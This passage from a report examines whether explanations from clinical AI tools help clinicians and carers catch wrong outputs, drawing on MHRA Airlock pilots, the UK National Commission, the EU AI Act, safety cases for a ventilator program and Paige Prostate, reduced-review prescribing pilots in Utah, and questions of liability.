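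Delegates thought that too little detail could lead to blind trust and too much could overwhelm the reader. They favoured a short summary that readers could expand for more detail, and wanted explanations to show what the system had left out. They also suggested that the MHRA provide a template for written statements of how a system works. One argument was that a little knowledge can make users overconfident, so developers should design for people with minimal expertise.

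The MHRA presents these views as workshop findings, not as its policy. Some go further than the evidence. Delegates expected explanations to let clinicians accept or override recommendations with confidence, but in Jabbour's trial, heat maps did little to restore the accuracy that clinicians lost when using a biased model. Delegates also saw value in comparing explanations with what clinicians find plausible. That could lead a manufacturer to reject a faithful explanation because it looks odd, even when the oddity is the first sign of a fault.

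### OncoFlow and the survey of 16 clinicians

OncoFlow is a program that prepares cancer cases for the hospital meetings where specialists agree on treatment. One part extracts facts from medical reports, and another matches them to treatment guidelines. In the Airlock, its developers wanted to find out whether simpler models would be easier to explain than language models but less accurate.

The study used 9,000 tissue reports and 3,000 scan reports from breast cancer patients at Barts Health, an NHS trust in London. It compared fixed rules, a language model and a mixture of the two for extracting facts from the reports. The rules could find dates and numbers but couldn't reliably connect a tumour's features with other findings in the report. Language models extracted the relevant facts with up to 90% accuracy.

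The developers matched treatments using a language model that first retrieves passages from the guidelines. The best version found the relevant guidelines from Europe and from NICE, which writes England's national clinical guidelines, with 92% accuracy, and matched drug treatment protocols with 100% accuracy. But the MHRA reports that 3.4% of outputs contained hallucinations (plausible but false statements) and that the system tended to overgeneralise where the guidelines had gaps.

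Shapley values showed that the extraction model depended most on whether the cancer had spread to distant organs and on HER2 status, a tumour marker that affects the choice of drugs. LIME showed that lymph node involvement and tumour size were among the main influences on treatment suggestions. These factors are medically sensible, but the results include no measure of whether the explanations were faithful or helped anyone find the 3.4%.

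The comparison also couldn't show whether a more accurate system has to be less explainable, because the simple method worked so badly that nobody would choose it, however clear its rules were. A fairer test would compare the language model with the best readable system developers could build.

The developers then surveyed 16 clinicians about the explanations they wanted from decision-support tools:

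- 12 rated understanding the AI's reasoning as extremely important
- 7 wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, 6 preferred step-by-step reasoning and 3 were satisfied with a brief summary
- 15 valued knowing how much weight the system gave each clinical feature
- 9 wanted uncertainty explained in detail, and the other 7 wanted uncertain outputs flagged
- 1 was comfortable accepting a recommendation without any reasoning

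The clinicians also expected more detail in urgent or high-risk situations. The MHRA report uses this to support matching the amount of explanation to a device's risk class. However, urgent decisions leave the least time for reading, as the FDA's guidance recognises. For a patient who is rapidly getting worse, one decisive measurement might be more useful than a full breakdown.

### SmartGuideline's two kinds of evidence

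SmartGuideline answers doctors' questions using NICE guidance and other British sources, and refers them to the original text. Its manufacturer, AutoMedica, compared it with ChatGPT-4o. Doctors assessed 436 answers from each system without knowing which system had written each one.

| | SmartGuideline | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with hallucinations | 0 | 23 (5.3%) |
| Questions left unanswered | 5 (1.1%) | 3 (0.7%) |
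| Likelihood score | 2 | 3 |
| Severity score | 1 | 3 |
| Risk score (likelihood × severity) | 2, low | 9, high |

This is a real attempt to turn test results into an entry in a risk file, and the difference in hallucinations between SmartGuideline and ChatGPT is large. But SmartGuideline's severity score is questionable. It was given a 1 for hallucinations because the testers saw none, but severity is how bad the harm would be if an error occurred, and an invented drug dose is just as dangerous when it is rare. With a severity of 3, the same as ChatGPT's, SmartGuideline's risk score would have been 6 instead of 2.

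Finding no hallucinations in 436 answers also doesn't rule them out. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.7%, or about one answer in 145. At that rate, a practice that asked 50 questions a day would see a hallucination roughly every three days.

Explainability had no such score. Nineteen trainee GPs tried the tool in a workshop and rated some of its answers. Of those who responded, 83% rated the answers' explainability as moderate or strong, and all thought scientific and clinical consensus supported the answers at least moderately. The MHRA states that this did not establish how much explainability clinicians need to trust the tool, and that the amount probably varies with their knowledge of medicine, the patient and digital tools.

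A threshold based on trust would not have helped much, because a doctor can trust a wrong answer. AutoMedica could have set a threshold for error detection using material it already had. It could have shown the trainees the 23 answers with hallucinations among correct ones, some with links to the guidelines and some without, and counted how many they rejected with and without links.

### Whether preference surveys can show that a risk is controlled

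A safety officer needs to know whether explanations help staff catch more false alerts. Suppose a home with 50 residents uses an alert as accurate as the one in the Japanese nursing-home study. The home would have about 73 alerts a year, about 64 of them false. If staff catch half of the false alerts without an explanation, they miss 32. If they catch three-quarters with an explanation, they miss only 16, and the officer has a reason to lower the likelihood in the hazard log. If they still catch half, the likelihood should stay the same.

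A survey can't provide either figure. Twelve of 16 clinicians consider explanations extremely important, which shows that they want explanations but not that they would catch more errors with them. Preferences can even be misleading, as they were in Wagner and Schlippe's study of doctors.

Surveys can still show that carers misunderstand a word on the screen, or that nurses would never open a second page. This is worth knowing before a costly trial, because an explanation that nobody reads can't control a hazard. The Airlock was a pilot meant to explore regulatory problems, and its workshop recommended testing explanations carefully with users. A manufacturer would be wrong to copy the survey's percentages into the hazard log as proof that a control works.

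The effect of an explanation could also change after release. Another Airlock product, a dashboard called FAMOS, tracks how often NHS staff agree with an AI system. In a test covering 180 reports at two hospitals, it identified over-reliance at one of them, partly because of fatigue and time pressure. Agreement alone is hard to interpret, because staff should agree often with an accurate system. Checking a sample of the cases where staff agreed would show how many of the system's errors they had accepted.

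### The UK National Commission

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on future rules. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that respondents asked for transparency, explainability and human responsibility for clinical judgement.

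The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the main ones. New AI models would begin under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation only after proving safe in real use. Manufacturers and the NHS would monitor devices throughout their working lives, and the public could look up safety information about a particular device, including harmful incidents.

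Some recommendations bear more directly on explanations. The Commission calls for user-centred design and transparency for the people who use devices, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It also recommends that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers state which risk controls each is responsible for. For Mrs Hale's alert, a contract could require the manufacturer to block unlikely weights and the home to keep scales available at all hours. That would be much clearer than a general statement that staff must check the output.

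The most promising recommendation is that the MHRA should guide manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people actually use a device, during design and testing. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety problems in England, welcomes this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). If the MHRA used the new guidance to ask manufacturers for error detection rates for any explanation they list as a control, it would fill the gap that the Airlock left. The guidance would also need to include carers among the users.

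Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology working group, said that honesty about uncertainty should help patients and clinicians judge when to question an output. Helping them judge this is a better aim for an explanation than gaining their trust, because the system may be wrong.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the MHRA opened applications the same day for a third phase of the Airlock, on how devices are monitored after release. Accepting a recommendation doesn't change the law, so for now manufacturers must follow the existing device regulations.

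### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including AI in medical devices that need an independent conformity assessment before sale. Mrs Hale's home is in England, so the Act would matter to the alert's manufacturer only if it also sold the program in the EU.

Article 13 requires providers, usually manufacturers, to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. Deployers are the organisations and professionals who use the system. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, its performance for particular groups of people and any features that help explain its output. This information would help clinicians make several of the checks they need to make, such as whether the tool suits the patient.

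Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A care worker who has to call the GP whenever the score passes 60, even after finding a typing error, would have very little of that authority.

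These articles give explanations a legal purpose but set no minimum error detection rate. A nurse who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong score at the end of a night shift.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers only the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include emergency triage of patients and decisions on eligibility for public healthcare, but not medical devices in general. A patient in the EU whose doctor acted on an alert like Mrs Hale's would normally have no right to an explanation under this article.

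The Act took effect in stages after August 2024. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act as adopted applied the high-risk duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as 2 August 2028. Under either timetable, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind device manufacturers as of December 2026.

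A separate proposal could change how these duties apply to medical devices. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes the Commission's plan of 16 December 2025 to move device law from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the Act. Most of the Act's high-risk duties apply to Section B products only through the law for that type of product. Osborne Clarke's *EU MDR and IVDR poised to remain main framework for medical AI* (2026) explains that the move would make the EU's device regulations the main framework and reduce duplicate assessments, while keeping some AI-specific requirements. The effect on explanations would depend on how much of Articles 13 and 14 lawmakers carried over into device law.

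Relatives have less protection under the Act than professionals. Someone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, so Article 13 does not require the provider to help a daughter interpret the output of the app she uses to check her father's heel. EU device law requires instructions that the intended user can readily understand, but she could understand all of them and still be unable to tell that a result of "healing normally" is wrong.

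## Explanations as evidence in a safety case for deployment

A hazard log can record that the software prompts staff to repeat a weighing and that the home owns scales. Before the home switches the alert on, somebody still has to make a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that these controls make the alert safe enough for residents like Mrs Hale.

A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as "this alert is acceptably safe for the residents of this home". Its writers divide this into narrower claims, such as that staff correct false alerts before anyone changes a resident's treatment, until evidence can support each claim directly. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a receipt for weighing scales is good evidence that the home owns them, but not that anyone uses them when an alert appears.

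Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with claims in rectangles, evidence in circles, and a diamond marking any unfinished part of the argument. The drawing makes it easier to spot a claim with no evidence beneath it.

### A program for taking patients off ventilators

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) presents part of a safety case for a program that predicts when an intensive-care patient can come off a ventilator. If doctors remove the patient's breathing tube too early, they may urgently have to put it back, and if they leave it in too long, the patient risks complications such as pneumonia. The safety case's top claim is therefore that the program meets one safety requirement, to predict readiness at the right time.

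The researchers divided this claim by stage of development: preparing the data, choosing a type of model, training it and testing it. They chose a neural network that uses 25 facts about the patient. It scored 0.923 for distinguishing patients who were ready from those who weren't, compared with 0.827 for the best readable model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They judged the extra accuracy worth the loss of readability and used post-hoc explanations to examine the network.

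During training, the researchers had to decide whether to include patients whose doctors had put the tube back within 48 hours. They trained one version of the model with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two versions disagreed. The first version had wrongly predicted that the test patient was ready. The researchers then estimated how much each training record had helped or harmed that prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful records came from the group whose tube had been put back, so the researchers left that group out when training the final version. This supported the claim that the training reflected the safety requirement.

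It was a sensible use of an explanation because it led to a specific change in the model. But the researchers examined only one prediction this way, and leaving the group out changed overall accuracy only slightly. Real intensive care units also have patients who need the tube put back, so a hospital would want to know how the final version performs on them.

In testing, ranking the factors by their influence on the model's predictions supported the claim that those predictions had a valid medical basis. The patient's level of sedation came first, followed by the amount of oxygen supplied and the ventilator's mode. Age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence. The top factors were relevant according to both clinicians and a published checklist. However, clinicians choose the ventilator's mode, so the model may partly be detecting that they have already started to take the patient off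 the ventilator, which the ranking cannot rule out.

The last explanation concerned robustness, meaning that small changes in the inputs shouldn't reverse the prediction. The program gave a 78-year-old woman a score of 0.93, and any score above 0.5 means the patient should stay on the ventilator. Software produced three altered versions of her record that reversed the prediction, and even the closest two changed five of the 25 facts. Jia and colleagues treat this as evidence of robustness for this patient, but they mark the claim about the whole model as unfinished because one patient isn't enough. Three examples also can't rule out a smaller change that would reverse her result. Mrs Hale's alert would do badly on this test, since one mistyped weight raised her score from 34 to 78.

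Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how good an explanation is, and even a good explanation needs a clinician's judgement to justify what the model does. The safety case would still need conventional software checks and, often, clinical trials. Nobody had yet used the program on patients.

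### Finding faults in development and catching errors in use

All three explanations helped the people developing the ventilator program. Jia and colleagues raise the possibility that clinicians could also use them at the bedside, for example to see what would have to change before a patient is ready.

Developers and clinicians use explanations under different conditions. A developer can spend weeks comparing thousands of past cases, knows what happened to those patients and can retrain the model. A nurse is assessing one patient, doesn't know the right answer and may have to act within minutes. A ranking of the model's inputs, averaged over a set of records, might show a developer that the model relies on ethnicity, but it can't show the nurse that this morning's oxygen reading came from a loose sensor.

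A safety case should claim separately that explanations helped developers find faults and that they help users reject wrong outputs. To support the first claim, a manufacturer could list the faults, the changes it made and the results of retesting the model. To support the second, it needs to report users' error detection rate. If the case puts both claims under a single "explainability" heading, a hospital manager could easily take evidence for the first as proof of the second.

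### Paige Prostate in an NHS hospital

Paige Prostate is software that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies. In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) examined its use at one of three NHS trusts in a study. Two of the seven authors had worked for the manufacturer.

The hospital laboratory stains thin slices of tissue, mounts them on slides and scans them. The software analyses each scan, and the pathologist, who makes the diagnosis, can press an "AI button" to see the result. If the software detects possible cancer, it marks the single most suspicious spot, called the focus of interest. It also provides a tissue map that obscures everything the software classifies as harmless, a grade for the cancer and measurements of the tumour. Otherwise, it reports only that it has not detected suspicious tissue.

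A team with clinical, machine-learning and safety expertise went through this workflow step by step. They considered what would happen if an output was missing, unwanted, late or partly wrong, and identified eight hazards.

| | Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | The software misses cancer on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| H2 | It flags a slide that has no cancer | Low | Significant | Moderate |
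| H3 | It correctly flags a slide, but the focus marks harmless tissue | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| H4 | It correctly flags a slide, but the map leaves out some of the cancer | Low | Minor | Minor |
| H5 | It correctly flags a slide, but the map includes harmless tissue as well as the cancer | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| H6 | It correctly flags a slide, but the map shows only harmless tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
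| H7 | Its grade differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| H8 | The result arrives late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

"Significant" is the highest level of severity and means death or permanent harm.

Some risks came from the trust's own arrangements, not all of which the manufacturer could have foreseen. The trust removed patients' identities before sending scans to the software, so a result could be matched to the wrong patient. It reduced this risk by creating a unique web link for each patient.

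Jia and colleagues treat the focus and the map as a form of explanation as well as part of the output, because both show the pathologist where the software has detected possible cancer. They list the focus as a control against false positives (H2). A pathologist who sees only harmless tissue at the marked spot has a reason to reject the flag.

The same reasoning can cause a missed cancer when the software marks the wrong spot (H3). In an earlier study of the software without the tissue map, a pathologist correctly judged that a slide contained cancer. The software also classified the slide as cancerous but marked a harmless spot, and the pathologist changed the diagnosis to benign. The pathologist probably recognised that the spot was harmless, but wrongly concluded that the whole slide was clear.

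The map is a control for this hazard because it shows every suspicious area. For one patient in the hospital, the focus marked harmless tissue while the cancer, 0.6 mm long, was elsewhere on the slide. The map included the cancer, but it also included some harmless areas, which is hazard H5. Adding the map therefore reduced one risk but introduced hazards H4 to H6.

When the software misses cancer altogether, it shows no focus and no map, so neither marking helps. The controls for this hazard (H1) are testing before release, training, an instruction that the pathologist makes the final decision, and an extra laboratory stain. Patients usually have several samples, so another slide may still reveal the cancer.

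The "negligible" severity rating for a misplaced focus is doubtful. The ratings are meant to describe the risk before a pathologist intervenes, but the harm is negligible only if the pathologist still finds the cancer. Jia and colleagues based the rating on what had happened in the hospital so far, and they accept that it would have to change if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the slide.

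The top claim in their safety case is that the hospital has enough controls for the risks of using the software. Beneath it are claims about missed cancers, false positives, partly wrong outputs and late results. Each of these rests on claims that particular controls deal with particular causes, for example that the patient links prevent mix-ups.

The five lowest claims each have a diamond beneath them because the evidence was still to come from the wider study and the hospital's safety team, so the published case is a plan for an argument. It also includes no measure of how often pathologists catch the software's errors, although it lists the instruction that pathologists make the final decision as a control for seven of the eight hazards.

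### The claim that the user will notice in time

Many safety cases for clinical AI depend on some version of the claim that the user will notice a wrong output in time. If the explanation is supposed to make this happen, the claim has six premises, and each needs its own evidence.

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The user sees an explanation when the output is wrong | Tests with every kind of error, including missed findings, and records of how often users open the explanation |
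| The explanation is faithful | Experiments that change an input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies |
| The user can check it | A review of known errors, counting how many the explanation would have exposed |
| Someone with enough time and competence reads it before acting | Observation of ordinary shifts, including nights, and tests of what users understand |
| Users catch enough errors | A trial with realistic errors, with and without the explanation, that also counts the correct outputs users reject |
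| The detection rate lasts | Further measurements after months of use and after changes to the tool or the workflow |

Paige Prostate fails the first premise for missed cancers, because a slide with no detected cancer has no markings to check. Mrs Hale's alert meets the first three premises for the mistyped weight. It fails the fourth if the GP reduces the diuretic dose during the phone call and the care worker fetches the scales afterwards, because the GP then finds the error too late.

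Evidence that an explanation is faithful and that users read it helps to show whether a good trial result will apply elsewhere. A manufacturer might object that only the detection rate matters if users catch 90% of errors in a good trial, but this is a fair point only about the errors in that trial. The intensive-care doctors who stopped 83% of unsafe doses had already chosen their own doses, so they may not have needed the explanations. Doctors who see the recommendation first might do much worse, even with the same explanations.

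The share of errors that users catch greatly affects how many patients are at risk. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs a year and 500 are wrong. If users catch 90% of the errors, 50 get through, or about one a week. If they catch 50%, 250 get through, or about five a week. The tool's accuracy is 95% in both cases, so a safety case that reports only accuracy would not show the difference.

The explanation deserves credit only for helping users catch errors they would otherwise have missed. If they catch half of the errors without it and 90% with it, it stops another 200 errors a year. If they already catch 88% without it, it stops only 10 more. It could also make users reject correct outputs. If they wrongly reject an extra 2% of the 9,500 correct ones, that is 190 more patients whose care may suffer.

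A small trial can't establish with much confidence that users catch 90% of errors. If they catch 18 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%, so they could miss between about 6 and 160 errors each year. If they catch 180 of 200, the range narrows to between about 30 and 75. Before seeing the results, a hospital should decide how many missed errors it can accept, based on the harm they could cause.

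### Whether people keep checking

A detection rate measured before deployment may not last. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) warns that human oversight may not work as a "fixed" safety control, because people may check less carefully as they come to trust a tool. This phase of the AI Airlock ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and examined seven products.

One of the products, TORTUS, listens to consultations and drafts the notes. Its precision score in real use was 0.989 out of 1, and workshop participants noted that such reliable performance could lead users to check less. This concern is reasonable, but the report does not measure whether they did.

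If checking does decline, a more accurate tool could lead to more missed errors. Suppose an update reduces the 500 wrong outputs to 200, but users trust the tool more and their detection rate falls from 90% to 50%. The number of missed errors rises from 50 to 100, even though the manufacturer could truthfully report that the update had removed more than half of the tool's errors.

MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* describes a February 2026 discussion of this problem. The discussion was about an NHS tool that summarises patients' notes and lets clinicians edit and rate the summaries. Participants suggested watching for shorter review times and less feedback. The programme report adds the extent of users' edits as another possible sign.

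These signals are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Review time may fall because nurses have learned where to look, and edits may become rarer because the summaries have improved. Agreement rates are also hard to interpret because, as the MHRA acknowledges of the FAMOS dashboard, they don't show who was right. A sudden change in any of these signals is a good reason to investigate, but it can't replace measuring the detection rate again.

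One way to measure the detection rate is for an expert to recheck a sample of outputs that staff have accepted. If staff accepted every correct output in the example with 500 errors in 10,000 outputs, a sample of 200 accepted outputs would contain about one error at a detection rate of 90% and about five at 50%. Chance could easily hide that difference, so a hospital would need a larger sample or several rounds of checks. Jia and colleagues also recommend regularly auditing pathologists' diagnoses against the AI's outputs and recording why pathologists disagreed with the software.

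Participants in the February workshop attributed overreliance to the system, the workplace and time pressure rather than to individual users. They thought manufacturers were responsible for designing tools that support real review, instead of just adding a step where someone clicks "approve". Paige's AI button is one attempt to do this. The result stays hidden until the pathologist presses the button, but they could press it before looking at the slide.

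The programme report recommends that the MHRA give guidance on how to show that human oversight is meaningful. It also recommends that manufacturers monitor whether oversight remains meaningful, and that the bodies that approve devices consider how to assess this over a device's life. Manufacturers who follow this advice will have to treat the user's check as a safety component that can become less effective over time.

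### Planned reductions in review

Sometimes an organisation reduces checking deliberately. DeepX, which makes a tool for sorting skin lesions that might be cancer, used the Airlock to explore whether it could plan in advance for clinicians to confirm fewer of the tool's outputs. Workshop participants thought reducing oversight was likely to be a significant change, which could require a new regulatory assessment. That seems right even if the software stays the same, because the safety case would lose one of its controls.

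Utah has begun to do this with prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot that began in October, in which AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of skin products. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

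For the first hundred patients, the physician can stop a wrong prescription. After that, the safety case can rely on the physician's review to find a mistake, correct the patient's treatment and protect later patients, but not to prevent the first dose. This may be acceptable for an acne cream, because most mistakes would cause little lasting harm, but it would be a poor arrangement for a change to Mrs Hale's heart medicine.

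A hundred patients is also a small sample. If the physician finds no serious errors among them, the true rate of such errors could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

Other pilots in the state have similar stages. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the company Doctronic can renew those prescriptions autonomously. After that, about 10% are checked. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot.

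The Utah Department of Commerce describes targets for a third company, Legion. Physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions reach the pharmacy, and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and must agree on more than 99% before the company can move to monthly samples.

Physicians' agreement with the AI is a risky basis for reducing review. A physician who approves everything without reading it would produce 100% agreement, so a company could qualify for less review because its physicians were careless. In a better test, physicians would make their own decisions before seeing the AI's, and an independent expert would settle the disagreements. A company could also mix in requests that the AI should refuse and count how many wrong approvals the physicians catch.

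### Who bears the remaining risk

Even with a 90% detection rate, 50 wrong outputs a year get through in the example. Patients suffer any harm that follows, and someone has to answer for it. If the safety case lists "the clinician checks" as the control, each missed error can look like one clinician's mistake.

*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on Shared CAIRE, a British project that studied how AI advice affects clinicians. NHS doctors held mock consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean, with different kinds of AI support. When asked who would be liable if something went wrong, several doctors answered "Me". Clinicians and patient representatives widely agreed with them.

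Lawton and colleagues think this is broadly correct under current British law. They warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", taking on legal responsibility for faults in systems they did not design. British product liability law dates from 1987 and is difficult to apply to AI. The EU has updated its rules, but the changes don't apply in the UK.

Liability can also weaken the clinician's check. If a doctor rejects the AI's advice and the patient comes to harm, a lawyer will ask why. Following the advice may feel safer, and Lawton and colleagues cite research in which jurors considered it more reasonable for a doctor to accept even unusual AI advice than to reject it. Doctors in the mock consultations also described feeling doubtful, guilty or "bewildered" when they disagreed with the tool. In a survey, 54% of doctors said they would be confident ignoring AI advice they disagreed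 with, but doctors may overestimate how easy this will be with a patient in the room.

The project recommends that AI tools give clinicians information but not recommendations until the law changes. Most of the doctors preferred this, and it leaves them freer to consider what the patient wants. But information can also mislead. Mrs Hale's alert misled her GP even though it didn't recommend a treatment.

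Its other main proposal is that the organisations that design, make and deploy a system should share liability for its faults, while clinicians remain responsible for their decisions. This fits how a safety case works. If a hospital approves a tool knowing that about 50 errors a year will get past its staff, it has accepted that risk, and so has the manufacturer that supplied the figures. Neither should then be able to treat one of those errors as unexpected and blame it on a single careless doctor.

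Utah's agreement with Nolla Health leaves some responsibility with the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows patients physically harmed by the technology to seek any remedy under laws that the agreement doesn't waive. The agreement also specifies that it is not a state endorsement of the company's use of AI.

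Shared CAIRE studied clinicians, so it doesn't settle what a care worker should be held responsible for. A fair safety case would assign care workers only checks they can carry out, and would name who is responsible for making those checks possible. If an agency worker has no key to the room where the scales are kept, they can't weigh Mrs Hale at night, so the home should not blame them for missing the typing error.
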